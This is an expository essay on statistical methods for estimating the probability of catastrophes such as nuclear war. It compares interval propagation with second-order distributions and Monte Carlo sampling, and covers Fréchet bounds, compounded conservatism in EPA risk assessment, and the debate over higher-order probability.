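# Intervals versus second-order distributions in multi-step estimates of catastrophe

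## Two ways to carry uncertainty through a chain of steps

Risk analysts can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened by counting past cases, so they work out a sequence of events that would lead to it, estimate the probability of each event given the earlier ones, and multiply those probabilities. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment and use it for nuclear power plants and spacecraft. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman thinks the method is promising for nuclear war too, but that it needs much more research first.

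Analysts are often unsure of the probability of each step, and they have two common ways to carry that uncertainty through when they multiply the probabilities. They can set a lower and an upper limit for each step and calculate the lowest and highest products those limits allow. Or they can put a probability distribution over each uncertain number, have a computer draw values from the distributions thousands of times, and see how the products are distributed. Given the same limits, sampling usually produces a much narrower range.

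### A question to a mailing list

Scott Ferson, a risk analyst at the firm Applied Biomathematics, asked the subscribers of RISKANAL, a mailing list for risk analysts, what they could say about the product of two quantities, A and B. A is between 0.2 and 0.4, B is between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing more is known about either. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson 1996) reports their answers, which showed how divided his colleagues were.

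Fifty-five people replied. About two-thirds multiplied the lower limits together (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06) and the upper limits together (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), and gave just the interval from 0.06 to 0.2 as their answer for AB. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic answer. Most of these spread probability evenly over each range, drew A and B at random, and multiplied. Two respondents instead spread probability evenly from 0.06 to 0.2.

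Everyone agreed on the outer limits of AB, but the samplers also claimed that values near the middle were more likely. Their method, with A and B drawn independently, puts about 70% of the products in the middle half of the range and only about 1% in its top tenth. Ferson asked what in the problem justified this extra weight on central values, and he could find nothing. The wording allows A to be 0.4 and B to be 0.5 every time, which would make AB always 0.2. He was slightly kinder to the two people who gave a flat distribution, but he thought they too had claimed more than anyone could deduce.

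The samplers can reply with the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace. Under this principle, someone with no reason to favour one value over another should give them all equal weight, since any other choice would express information they don't have. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya answer in *Whereof one cannot speak* that not knowing the probabilities is different from knowing that they are equal. Infinitely many distributions fit between a minimum and a maximum, and the uniform distribution is just one of them.

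The mailing-list replies show another problem with Laplace's principle. Applying it to A and B gives the distribution for AB with the hump in the middle, but applying it directly to AB, about which we know equally little, gives the two dissenters' flat distribution. Both groups could cite the same principle and still disagree about how likely a product near 0.2 is.

Specialists worked on a similar problem at a 2002 workshop held by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government engineering laboratory. One quantity lay between 0.1 and 1, another between 0 and 1, and the task was to add them and raise the sum to the power of the first. *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop*, by Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues, reports that almost all the papers that answered gave the interval 0.692 to 2. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It may reflect who chose to attend, as the summary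 acknowledges, and some people who disliked the question didn't answer it. Roger Cooke, of the technical university in Delft, called the problems "bizarre". Tony O'Hagan, of the University of Sheffield, did not believe that anyone in a real situation could know only that a quantity lies in an interval.

Ferson and colleagues gave examples where they thought people know only the limits of a quantity. An inspector who finds a component working at one check and broken at the next knows only that it failed some time in between. A laboratory may be able to establish only that the concentration of a chemical is below what its equipment can detect. These are fair examples, but neither is much like the probability of a step towards a catastrophe, where the limits themselves tend to come from someone's judgment.

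### Multiplying the steps

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. For example, the probability that a randomly chosen person is in hospital today is small, but it is large given that the person broke a hip yesterday.

Martin Hellman's estimate of nuclear war shows how conditional probabilities link up. In Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a course handout, Hellman considers only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba, and he breaks the path into four steps:

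1. Something happens that could set off a major crisis over Cuba.
2. It does set off a crisis.
3. The crisis crosses the nuclear threshold.
4. Crossing the threshold leads to full-scale war.

He counted three events of the first kind in fifty years, or 6% a year. One of the three, the American missiles in Turkey, led to a major crisis, so he put the second step at one third. Multiplying the two gives 2% a year. Multiplying is right because, in 300 years at these rates, 18 years would contain a potential trigger and 6 of those triggers would produce a crisis, which is 2% of the 300 years.

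The general rule is the chain rule of probability. For four steps,

P(catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where p₁ is the probability of the first step and each later p is the probability of its step given that all earlier steps have happened. Each of these p's is a *step probability*, and a *chain* is a sequence of steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to happen. The rule is exact, and it does not require the steps to be unrelated. A crisis makes nuclear use far more likely than it is in an ordinary year, and p₃ already takes account of this because it is the probability of nuclear use *given* a crisis. An analyst who used the probability for an ordinary year would get an answer that is far too low.

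The 6% and the one third are point estimates, or single best guesses, which Hellman could take from history. He had no history for the third step, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon against an opponent able to retaliate. Instead he had the opinions of people who lived through 1962, which ranged from about 1% (McGeorge Bundy, the national security advisor) to Kennedy's estimate of "somewhere between one out of three and even". Hellman thought the optimists had overlooked dangers that came to light only later, such as the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines, and he settled on a range of 10% to 50%.

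He also allowed that one could argue for a crisis rate as low as 1% or as high as 4% a year. Combining the two ranges gives a yearly probability of a Cuban crisis that turns nuclear between 1% × 10% = 0.1% and 4% × 50% = 2%. Neither range seems extreme by itself, but the top of the combined range is twenty times the bottom, and that doesn't yet include the fourth step.

### Limits, distributions and sampling

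That last calculation is *interval propagation*. An interval is a pair of limits with no weight assigned to the values between them. Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, call it the weakest statement one can make about a quantity. For a chain the arithmetic is easy. Raising any step probability can never lower the product, so the lowest product comes from setting every step to its lower limit and the highest from setting every step to its upper limit. (In more complicated formulas the extremes can hide in the interior of the ranges. Two papers from the Sandia workshop got the lower limit wrong because they checked only the corners.)

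Sampling requires more input from the analyst. Suppose she thinks the third step has a probability of about 30% but finds 15% and 45% plausible too. She can express this by putting more weight on values near 30% and less on those further away. This gives her a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over the value of a probability.

An analyst who has only a lower and an upper limit still has to choose a shape for the distribution between them, and two shapes are common. A *uniform distribution* puts equal weight on equal ranges of the value, so 10% to 20% weighs as much as 80% to 90%. A *log-uniform distribution* puts equal weight on equal ratios, so 1% to 10% weighs as much as 10% to 100%. Between limits of 10% and 100%, the median is 55% for the uniform distribution and about 32% for the log-uniform. People tend to pick the log-uniform when they are unsure of the order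 of magnitude.

*Monte Carlo sampling* then combines the steps. The computer draws one value from each step's distribution, say 50%, 20%, 80% and 30%, multiplies them to get 2.4%, and stores the result. It repeats this thousands of times, and the analyst reads off, for instance, the range that holds the middle 90% of the products. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used this method on a related problem, the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They put distributions on the uncertain quantities, drawing partly on Hellman's work for the probability of a crisis, and ran the simulation through a diagram of the routes by which a false alarm could lead to a launch.

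In the simplest version, the computer draws each step's value without regard to the others. This assumes *independent uncertainties*, which means that learning the true value of one step's probability would tell us nothing about another's. The assumption is easy to confuse with independence between the events themselves, which the chain rule does not require. Suppose an analyst has set up her conditional probabilities properly but suspects she is too optimistic about how leaders behave under pressure. If so, she is probably too optimistic about both step three and step four, and her uncertainties are not independent. At the other extreme is *complete dependence*, where the uncertain step probabilities all rise and fall together. Ferson noted in 1996 that most software packages assumed independence by default, so an analyst could adopt it without deciding to.

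### Variation and ignorance

Much of the quarrel on the mailing list arises because "uncertainty" covers two different conditions. Roy and Balch illustrate the first with a factory that makes parts half a metre long. The parts all differ slightly in length, and measuring more of them reveals the pattern of the differences but doesn't make the parts more alike. The technical literature calls this variation in the world aleatory uncertainty. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is the estimator's ignorance, which more information reduces.

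To see why this matters for a product, take Ferson's numbers and suppose a factory cuts rectangular plates whose lengths vary evenly between 0.2 and 0.4 metres and whose widths vary evenly and independently between 0.3 and 0.5 metres. About 70% of the plates will have areas in the middle half of the range, so the samplers' hump describes a fact about the plates that anyone could check by measuring them. Now suppose there is only one plate, of unknown size, with the same limits on its length and width. It has a single area, so the 70% can only describe how confident somebody is that the area falls in the middle half.

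In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) recommended using probability theory to carry variation through a calculation and interval analysis to carry ignorance. Under that rule, the sealed box gets only an interval.

Most step probabilities in a catastrophe chain look like the plate in the box, but Ferson's argument doesn't automatically carry over to them. He was writing about risk analysis for public health and the environment, where a probability is supposed to be a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. He acknowledged that most probability theorists now take it to measure a person's degree of belief. On their view, a distribution over one fixed, unknown number makes sense, and Ferson granted that a uniform distribution may be a reasonable way to represent such a number. He objected to mixing such beliefs into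 what regulators present as objective risk, whereas a catastrophe chain describes events that don't repeat and relies on judgment for most of its inputs anyway.

Researchers have still not settled this. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, collected about 370 candidate publications and found that probabilistic methods predominate, although their comparison lists interval analysis among the typical tools for ignorance and Monte Carlo simulation among those for variation. According to *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026), second-order distributions are now a well-established way to model ignorance in machine learning, but many researchers have argued that distributions suit ignorance poorly, and some use sets of possibilities instead.

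Ferson (2014) criticized both approaches in *Uncertainty*, a set of slides for the US advisory board on biosecurity. He wrote that analysts who use intervals risk "saying less than you know", which he called cowardice, while those who use probability theory risk "saying more than you know", which he called misleading.

### The four-step example

The difference between the methods is easy to see in a chain of four steps where each step's probability is known only to lie between 10% and 100%.

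If each of four steps has a probability between 10% and 100%, interval propagation multiplies the lower bounds to get 0.01% and the upper bounds to get 100%, a range that rules out very little.

Now give each step a log-uniform distribution between the same limits, treat the uncertainties as independent, and sample. The middle 90% of the products lie between about 0.11% and 9%, and half of all products fall below 1%. (Why they gather there is a matter of adding logarithms.)

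| | Low end | High end | High end ÷ low end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval propagation | 0.01% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Log-uniform sampling, independent uncertainties, middle 90% | about 0.11% | about 9% | about 80 |

The sampled row leaves out a tenth of the products by design, but that explains only part of the difference between the two rows. A reader of the first row has to take seriously the possibility that the catastrophe is more likely than not, while a reader of the second would conclude that even a 10% chance is improbable.

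The contrast grows as more steps are added. In his 2014 slides, Ferson used probability theory to combine a few very uncertain quantities, then dozens, and compared the results. The answer got tighter as the number of inputs grew, and he asked, "Where does this surety come from?"

In the four-step example, the analyst used the same four pairs of limits for both rows. For the second row she added a shape for each distribution and the assumption that the uncertainties are independent, without running an experiment or consulting an expert. These additions lowered the top of the range from 100% to 9%. The remaining question is whether she can justify the narrower range.

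## What an interval for the whole chain asserts

An analyst who reports a range of 0.01% to 100% for the four-step example claims only that the probability of the catastrophe lies in that range if each step probability lies between 10% and 100%. She isn't claiming that 50%, or any other value in the range, is her best guess.

### Why multiplying the limits gives exact bounds

The earlier draw of 50%, 20%, 80% and 30% has a product of 2.4%. Lowering the four values to 10% one at a time reduces the product to 0.48%, then 0.24%, 0.03% and 0.01%. Because the factors are always positive, lowering any one of them lowers the product, so no allowed combination multiplies to less than 0.01%. Likewise, raising any value raises the product, which reaches its maximum of 100% when all four values are 100%.

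A narrower range would exclude products that the limits on the steps allow. The limits allow all four steps to be 10% or all four to be 100%, and if the steps rise together from 10% to 100%, the product passes through every value in between. Multiplying the limits therefore gives exactly the range of allowed products.

This argument doesn't assume that the events are independent. Steps towards a catastrophe usually affect each other, and conditional step probabilities already allow for that. *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (Chrisman, 2013) gives an example with two independent coins, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. The probability of two heads is then between 1/16 and 9/16.

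Chrisman's example also shows why an analyst should keep the limits on the separate steps after multiplying them. He kept only the lowest and highest probability of every possible set of outcomes for the two coins. When the first coin then lands heads, those numbers allow the second coin's probability of heads to be anywhere from 1/8 to 7/8. That range is wider than the original 1/4 to 3/4, even though the first coin has nothing to do with the second, because the limits on the joint outcomes also fit coins that influence each other. If the first of the four steps in the chain happens, an analyst who kept the separate limits can drop that step and multiply the limits of the other three, which gives 0.1% to 100%.

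### When some combinations are impossible

The bounds are exact if every combination of allowed values is possible. Otherwise, the true probability still lies within the range, but the range may be much too wide.

Suppose a thief carrying stolen nuclear material has to get past two checkpoints. His chance of getting past each one is between 20% and 80%, depending on how many inspectors work there. Multiplying the limits gives him a 4% to 64% chance of getting past both. But suppose the checkpoints share a fixed staff, and moving inspectors from one to the other changes his two chances by equal and opposite amounts, so that they always add up to 100%. His chance of getting past both is then at most 50% × 50% = 25% and at least 20% × 80% = 16%. Reaching 4% or 64% would require both checkpoints to be fully staffed or both to be nearly empty, which the fixed staff rules out.

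A link that pushes all the step probabilities the same way does not narrow the range like this. Suppose one unknown fact, such as how leaders behave under pressure, makes all four steps likely or all four unlikely. The steps could all be at 10% or all at 100%, so the range for the four-step example is still 0.01% to 100%.

To narrow the range, the analyst needs a reason to exclude one of the two extreme combinations. For instance, if she is sure that at least one of the four steps has a probability of at most 50%, the top of the range falls from 100% to 50%. She would have to defend that claim like any other input, but it is about the world, and other people can examine it.

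### Probabilities that are not conditional

Experts often give the unconditional probability of an event, such as the failure of an early-warning system in the next ten years, when the chain requires the probability of failure given a crisis. Multiplying unconditional probabilities can make the estimate too low or too high.

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out what can still be said. For two events A and B, the Fréchet inequalities are

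max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, since the events must then overlap by at least the excess.

Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, give the example of two events with probabilities of 30% and 20%. If the events are independent, the probability that both happen is the product, 6%. If we don't know how the events are related, it could be anywhere from 0%, if they never coincide, to 20%, if the second happens only when the first does. Multiplying could therefore give an estimate that is too low by a factor of more than three.

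For four events, the lower limit is the sum of the probabilities minus 3, or zero if that is negative, and the upper limit is still the smallest of the four. Four events with a 50% chance each have a 6.25% chance of all happening if they are independent, but the Fréchet limits are 0% and 50%. The limits are closer together when the events are likely. At 90% each, they are 60% and 90%, and the independent answer is about 66%.

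Partial knowledge of the link between two events helps. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues worked through a case where the first event has a probability of 20% to 30%, the second 45% to 50%, and the correlation between them is between −0.2 and 0.4. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated events. Their answer falls between the ranges for full knowledge and for none:

| What the analyst knows about the link | Lowest probability of both | Highest probability of both |
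| --- | --- | --- |
| The events are independent | 9% | 15% |
| The correlation is between −0.2 and 0.4 | 5.0% | 24.2% |
| Nothing | 0% | 30% |

But an analyst can't choose just any correlation. For the events with probabilities of 30% and 20%, the usual formula with a correlation of −1 gives a −12.3% probability that both happen, which is impossible. Their correlation must be between about −0.33 and 0.76.

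It is usually better to avoid the problem by asking the expert for the conditional probability in the first place.

### Hard limits and percentiles

Everything so far treats the limits as hard, meaning that the true value cannot lie outside them. The upper limits of 100% in the four-step example are hard because no probability can exceed 100%, but the lower limits of 10% are hard only if the analyst has ruled out every smaller value.

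People asked for a range more often give one that they think will probably contain the truth. A common convention is to give the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. Hellman's range of 10% to 50% for a Cuban crisis turning nuclear seems closer to this than to a pair of hard limits. McGeorge Bundy's estimate was about 1%, so anyone who gives his opinion some weight can't treat 10% as a hard lower limit.

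Suppose an analyst gives each of four steps a range of 10% to 50% and means these limits as percentiles. Multiplying the lower limits together and the upper limits together gives 0.01% to 6.25% for the whole chain. The probability could still be higher, because the analyst never ruled out 70% for any step, and four steps at 70% give 24%. A planner who treats the limits as hard will wrongly conclude that a probability of 10% is impossible.

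She is 90% confident in each of her four ranges, so by the Fréchet inequalities, as calculated above, the chance that all four contain their true values is at least 60%. Whenever they all do, the product of the true values is between 0.01% and 6.25%. She can therefore be at least 60% confident in the multiplied range even if she knows nothing about how her errors are related, whereas the planner thought he could be certain of it.

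The resulting range usually isn't a 90% range either, even though it came from four 90% ranges. If her errors are unrelated, the product will typically fall outside it much less than 10% of the time, because when one step is above its range, others will often be well inside theirs.

When a calculation mixes hard limits with known distributions, an analyst can treat each in its own way. One problem in Ferson's 1996 paper concerns the product of a quantity A, which has hard limits of 0.2 and 0.3, and a quantity B, which follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 5. (A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve.) Spreading A evenly between its limits and sampling suggests that AB is below 1 about 15% of the time. But AB is below 1 half the time if A is always 0.2, and only about 2% of the time if A is always 0.3. With no information about A beyond its limits,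 the probability that AB is below 1 is somewhere between 2% and 50%.

### Compounded conservatism

Environmental regulators have argued for decades about the effect of multiplying several cautious numbers. To estimate the cancer risk from a polluted site, an assessor multiplies quantities such as the concentration of a chemical, the amount people take in, and the chemical's potency. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often had its assessors use deliberately high values for several of these. Critics objected that this made the product far more cautious than any one of the inputs, a problem they called compounded conservatism.

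The complaint was widespread. In *Perils of Prudence*, critics wrote that most policy makers knew the EPA's cancer estimates were upper bounds, but that far fewer realized how large the cumulative effect of the cautious assumptions could be. In *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992), a working group at the Massachusetts environment department listed "compounding conservativeness" as a common criticism.

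The EPA had decided that after a clean-up under Superfund, the federal programme for hazardous waste sites, no more than 5% to 10% of the people exposed should face a risk above the target. In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993), Burmaster and Harris argued that assessors who followed the agency's guidance would combine so many cautious assumptions that the clean-ups would protect people far more than that goal required.

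Viscusi et al. (1997), in *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, found that at 141 Superfund sites, the EPA's cautious inputs gave risk estimates 27 times as high as average inputs would have given. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of compounding, because even a single cautious input would push an estimate above the one based on averages.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, stated that if the inputs are statistically independent and the assessor sets each one at the same high percentile, such as the 95th, their product lies at a higher percentile than that. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each is relative to the others, and the percentile chosen. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two measures of this effect, the percentile at which the multiplied value falls and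 the ratio of that value to the value at the product's intended percentile. She applied both to simple products and to five published simulation analyses, and found the compounding dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

The calculation for a chain is short if every step is lognormal. Suppose each of four steps has a median of 10% and a 95th percentile of 30%, and the uncertainties are independent. Multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives 0.81%. To find out where 0.81% falls among the possible products, take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

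1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of each step probability. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so each step contributes 1.645σ.
2. Four such contributions put the logarithm of 0.81% at 4 × 1.645σ = 6.58σ above the centre for the product.
3. The standard deviation of a sum of four independent quantities with equal spread is √4 × σ = 2σ. It is not 4σ, because high values of some partly cancel low values of others.
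4. So 0.81% is 6.58σ ÷ 2σ = 3.29 standard deviations above the centre, which is the 99.95th percentile.

The analyst wanted a number with a 1 in 20 chance of being too low and got one with a 1 in 2,000 chance. The product's own 95th percentile is only 0.09%, so Cullen's ratio is 9. (A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so this one gives each step about a 1 in 3,500 chance of a "probability" above 100%. That hardly matters here, but it would with wider distributions.)

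The multiplied value is at the 99.95th percentile however uncertain the steps are, as long as they are all equally uncertain. If the logarithm of one step has ten times the spread of each of the others, that step accounts for most of the uncertainty in the product, and the multiplied value is at only about the 98th percentile.

Some critics claimed far more than this. They argued that if N inputs are each set at their 95th percentile, the chance that the product is too low is only 0.05^N, or about 1 in 3 million for five inputs. Finkel's *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* points out that this counts only the cases where all five inputs are above their 95th percentiles. The product can also be too low when one input is far above its 95th percentile and the other four are below theirs. Finkel calculated that three lognormal inputs at the 95th percentile give a product at the 99.8th,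 which has about a 1 in 500 chance of being too low. He compared this with the critics' 1 in 3 million, but that figure is for five inputs. Their figure for three is 1 in 8,000, so their error is smaller than his comparison suggests, though still large.

Chance that the true product exceeds the product of the 95th percentiles:

| Number of steps | The critics' shortcut | Independent lognormal steps, equal spread | Complete dependence |
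| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 460 | 1 in 20 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | about 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | about 1 in 3 million | about 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 20 |

The last column gives the main reply to the objection. Under complete dependence, every step probability is always at the same percentile of its own distribution. The product rises with that shared percentile, so it exceeds the product of the 95th percentiles exactly when the shared percentile is above 95, which happens 5% of the time. This is true for any number of steps and any shape of distribution. An analyst who multiplies 95th percentiles in this case therefore gets the 95th percentile of the product, with no compounding.

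The objection therefore depends on the uncertainties being independent, or at least far from completely dependent. Bogen stated this condition, but people can easily leave it out when they repeat the conclusion. Finkel described a simple way it can fail. An assessor who overlooks an indirect route by which a chemical reaches people may underestimate both the average concentration and the number of people exposed, and both errors lower the estimate.

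Finkel also reported a case where an estimate was less cautious than it looked. In 1987 the EPA cut its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, by a factor of 8.8, based on a model with 46 biological parameters, each set at a best estimate. Portier and Kaplan reran the model 1,000 times, drawing each parameter at random from its plausible range. The 95th percentile of their results was above the EPA's original estimate and more than ten times the revised one. This is only one chemical and one model, but no one in this case had multiplied a series of worst-case values.

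Some forms of dependence are worse than complete dependence. In another of Ferson's problems, two lognormal quantities have medians of 2 and 5, and the task is to find how often their product exceeds 14. If they are independent, the answer is 6.5%. With strong positive dependence it is about twice that, and if the analyst knows nothing about the dependence, it could be anything from 0% to 25%. Complete dependence pairs the highest values of one quantity with the highest of the other, so some products are far above 14. Pairing very high values with middling ones can put more products just over 14.

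Multiplying the four steps' 95th percentiles gives 0.81%. The product of the four probabilities can exceed that only if at least one step is above its own 95th percentile, and the chance of that is at most 4 × 5% = 20%, however the uncertainties are related. The chance that 0.81% is too low is 0.05% if the uncertainties are independent, 5% if they are completely dependent, and at most 20% if the analyst has no evidence about how they are related.

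## What a distribution over a probability asserts

When an analyst samples the four-step example, half of the products fall below 1%. Whether we can learn anything about the catastrophe from this depends on what her distributions for the steps describe. Her distribution for the third step could describe a frequency that nobody has measured, how far her own estimate would move if she learned more, or how much the experts she consulted disagree. People call all three uncertainty about a probability, but their distributions can have very different shapes for the same step.

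### An unmeasured frequency

People who see a risk estimate often ask how confident the analysts are in it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, found this question puzzling because a probability already expresses confidence. They made sense of it by separating two ideas that are both called probability. They used *frequency* for the share of trials in which something happens, which someone could measure, if only in a thought experiment, and *probability* for a degree of belief. A distribution over a frequency then expresses beliefs about an unknown number, just as a distribution over the height of a mountain would.

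Their example is a coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is one number, while a forecast of the share of heads in 10,000 tosses is a curve that puts more weight on the shares that seem more likely. The average of the curve is the probability for the next toss, but nobody can work out the curve from that number alone.

When the unknown is a frequency, data can determine much of the curve's shape. Musick (2013), in *Minimal Assumption Distribution Propagation in Belief Networks*, used a standard rule to learn conditional probabilities from databases. For a yes-or-no event, the rule starts with equal weight on every frequency f from 0% to 100%. After a successes and b failures, the weight on f is proportional to fᵃ(1 − f)ᵇ, which statisticians call a beta distribution. In the second step of Hellman's Cuban chain, one of three potential triggers had led to a major crisis. The rule turns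 this record into a distribution with a mean of 40%, whose middle 90% runs from about 10% to 75%. If 100 of 300 triggers had led to a crisis, the middle 90% would run only from about 29% to 38%. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, described a curve that starts out fat and would become a spike with lots of evidence.

This reading also answers an old objection, that if being unsure of a probability calls for a distribution over it, then being unsure of that distribution seems to call for another, and so on forever. *Measuring Uncertainty* avoids the regress by treating the lower level as objective chance and the upper level as belief. Because chances and beliefs are different kinds of thing, a reason to put a distribution over chances is not also a reason to put one over beliefs.

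An analyst whose distribution isn't about a chance or a frequency can't reply this way. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why someone who is uncertain about a probability should be certain about the distribution over it. In the four-step example, the analyst doesn't know the third step's probability to within a factor of ten, yet her distribution commits her to an exactly 50% chance that it is below 32%.

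The frequency of a catastrophe step is hard to define. Kaplan gave a one-off event, such as a mission to Mars, a single probability, and used a distribution over a frequency only for situations that repeat or that we can imagine repeating. We can imagine a thousand Cuban missile crises and ask how many turn nuclear, but we have to decide what stays the same from one to the next. The frequency would probably be different if the leaders and weapons varied than if Kennedy, Khrushchev and the nuclear torpedoes were in all of them. If every detail down to the last nerve cell is the same, perhaps all thousand turn out alike, and the frequency is 0% or 100%.

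Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, pointed out that a detailed enough mechanical model would predict nearly every coin toss with certainty if we knew exactly how the coin left the hand. The width of an analyst's distribution over a probability therefore depends partly on how much detail she chose to hold fixed.

### What more information would change

In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), Pearl preferred a reading he took from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which being unsure of a probability means knowing of some contingencies that are fairly likely to be true and would change the probability a lot if they were. A coin from someone's pocket and a coin from a crooked gambler's basement might both get a 50% probability of heads. For the gambler's coin, Pearl puts 80% on its being fair, 10% on its landing heads 60% of the time, and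 10% on its landing heads 40% of the time. The average is still 50%, but with a spread around it. For the pocket coin the spread is negligible, because nobody seriously suspects it of being loaded.

He also worked through an example from de Finetti about a football match. Someone's probability that the home team wins depends on whether the league suspends the star player, whether the field is dry, and whether the players get a bonus. If all three conditions are favourable, the chance of a win is 70%, and if none is, it is 40%. Weighting the eight combinations by their probabilities gives an average of 53%, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Then a member of the league committee says that the star will play, and the forecast makes a wet field more likely. The average rises to about 56%, and the standard deviation falls to about 6 points.

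The spread of a distribution over a probability can be read as the estimator's prediction of her own later beliefs. She can give a match a 53% chance without supposing that it has a true chance of 53%, or any true chance at all. This reading suits multi-step estimates of catastrophe better than one based on frequencies, since analysts can usually name some facts that would change their estimates. For a step involving nuclear use, one such fact is whether a submarine captain needs Moscow's permission to fire a nuclear torpedo.

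But the spread depends on which contingencies she counts. De Finetti warned that someone could get any spread he liked by choosing them cleverly, without changing the probability itself. Pearl gives the example of a hidden bell that rings if and only if the coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would move the probability of heads from 50% to 100%, and silence would move it to 0%, but the bell's existence is no reason to be less sure that the coin is fair. Pearl therefore leaves out an event's consequences and counts its causes and the alternative explanations of the evidence already observed.

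Pearl's rule gives the right answer for the bell but, uncomfortably, it can give a novice a narrow spread and an expert a wide one. Someone who knows almost nothing about nuclear command may be unable to think of any fact that would change her estimate, while an expert may be able to list twenty. Pearl remarked that people's sense of confidence often varies with the assumptions they happen to spell out.

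### The spread of expert opinion

Analysts often build the distribution for a step by surveying, say, forty people about the step's probability and treating their answers as a distribution over its true value.

Suppose one forecaster is sure that humanity's chance of survival is 50%. Another thinks the chance is either 1% or 99% and considers the two equally likely. If a survey asks for the probability of survival, both answer 50%, even though the first forecaster's second-order distribution has no spread and the second's has nearly as much as possible. A group made up entirely of either kind of forecaster would give only answers of 50%, so no statistical treatment of the answers could tell the two groups apart.

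An analyst who used the spread of answers as her distribution would report no uncertainty in either case, which is right for the first group but badly wrong for the second.

The opposite mistake is to read a survey's distribution as the belief of the experts surveyed. If half the experts answer 1% and the other half 99%, the survey gives a distribution just like the second forecaster's, but each expert may be quite sure of his own number, and perhaps none thinks the two numbers are equally likely to be right. The distribution describes the analyst's belief if she trusts both groups equally and is certain that one of them is exactly right.

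### The collapse argument

Some critics say that second-order distributions add nothing, because they collapse into a single probability as soon as anyone uses them. Suppose an analyst gives the weights w₁, w₂ and so on to the candidate values p₁, p₂ and so on for the probability of an event E. The argument then needs four premises:

1. Exactly one of the candidate values is correct, so the weights add up to 100%.
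2. If she learned that a particular candidate value was correct, she would adopt it as her probability for E.
3. Her weights are degrees of belief and follow the same rules as her other probabilities.
4. A bet on E pays according to whether E happens, no matter which candidate value is correct.

By the law of total probability, the first three premises give

P(E) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

which is the arithmetic mean of her distribution. With the fourth, the expected payoff of a single bet depends on this mean and on nothing else about the distribution. For instance, an even split between 3% and 33% calls for exactly the same bets as a firm 18%.

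In *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper that goes back to a 1987 workshop, the philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013) argues that a person's probability for E should equal the mean of her second-order distribution, because otherwise she would have to bet against herself. Suppose she quotes 10% for E, but her distribution is an even split between 1% and 39%, which averages 20%. Her distribution implies that she should be willing to pay $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if E happens, while her quoted figure implies that she should be willing to sell the same ticket for $10. A bettor could sell her the ticket for $20 and buy it back for $10, leaving her $10 poorer whether or not E happens.

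Kyburg also answered the reply that the two levels are different kinds of probability, with the lower level a long-run frequency and the upper level a belief. Suppose a gambler bets that the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die will be a two. The long-run share of twos doesn't settle the bet, because the tenth roll either is a two or isn't. The gambler can use a frequency only by turning it into a belief about that roll, and then both levels are beliefs and combine in the usual way. Kyburg concluded that a single joint distribution over the frequencies and the outcomes does everything that the two levels do.

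People felt surer of some probabilities than others long before this debate. Kyburg reports that Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), admitted to having this feeling. Savage thought it was useful only when we notice that our probabilities contradict each other, in which case we should adjust the ones we feel less sure of.

Pearl explained the collapse with a two-stage lottery, in which nature draws a coin from an urn of variously loaded coins and then tosses it. He argued that, for one toss, no experiment can distinguish this from a one-stage lottery with the same average chance of heads, and that a rational person would bet the same way on both. He went further than Kyburg, holding that even a distribution over the probability is unnecessary because an ordinary model of what causes E already implies how far the probability would move. *The Random Conditional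 Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) develops this idea for probabilistic programming languages, treating higher-order probabilities as real but deriving them from the original model.

For the four-step example, the argument makes most of the sampling unnecessary. The mean of a log-uniform distribution between 10% and 100% is about 39%. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so the chain's probability is 39% to the fourth power, or about 2.3%. Someone who accepts the distributions and their independence doesn't need to know how the products are spread to make one bet on the catastrophe.

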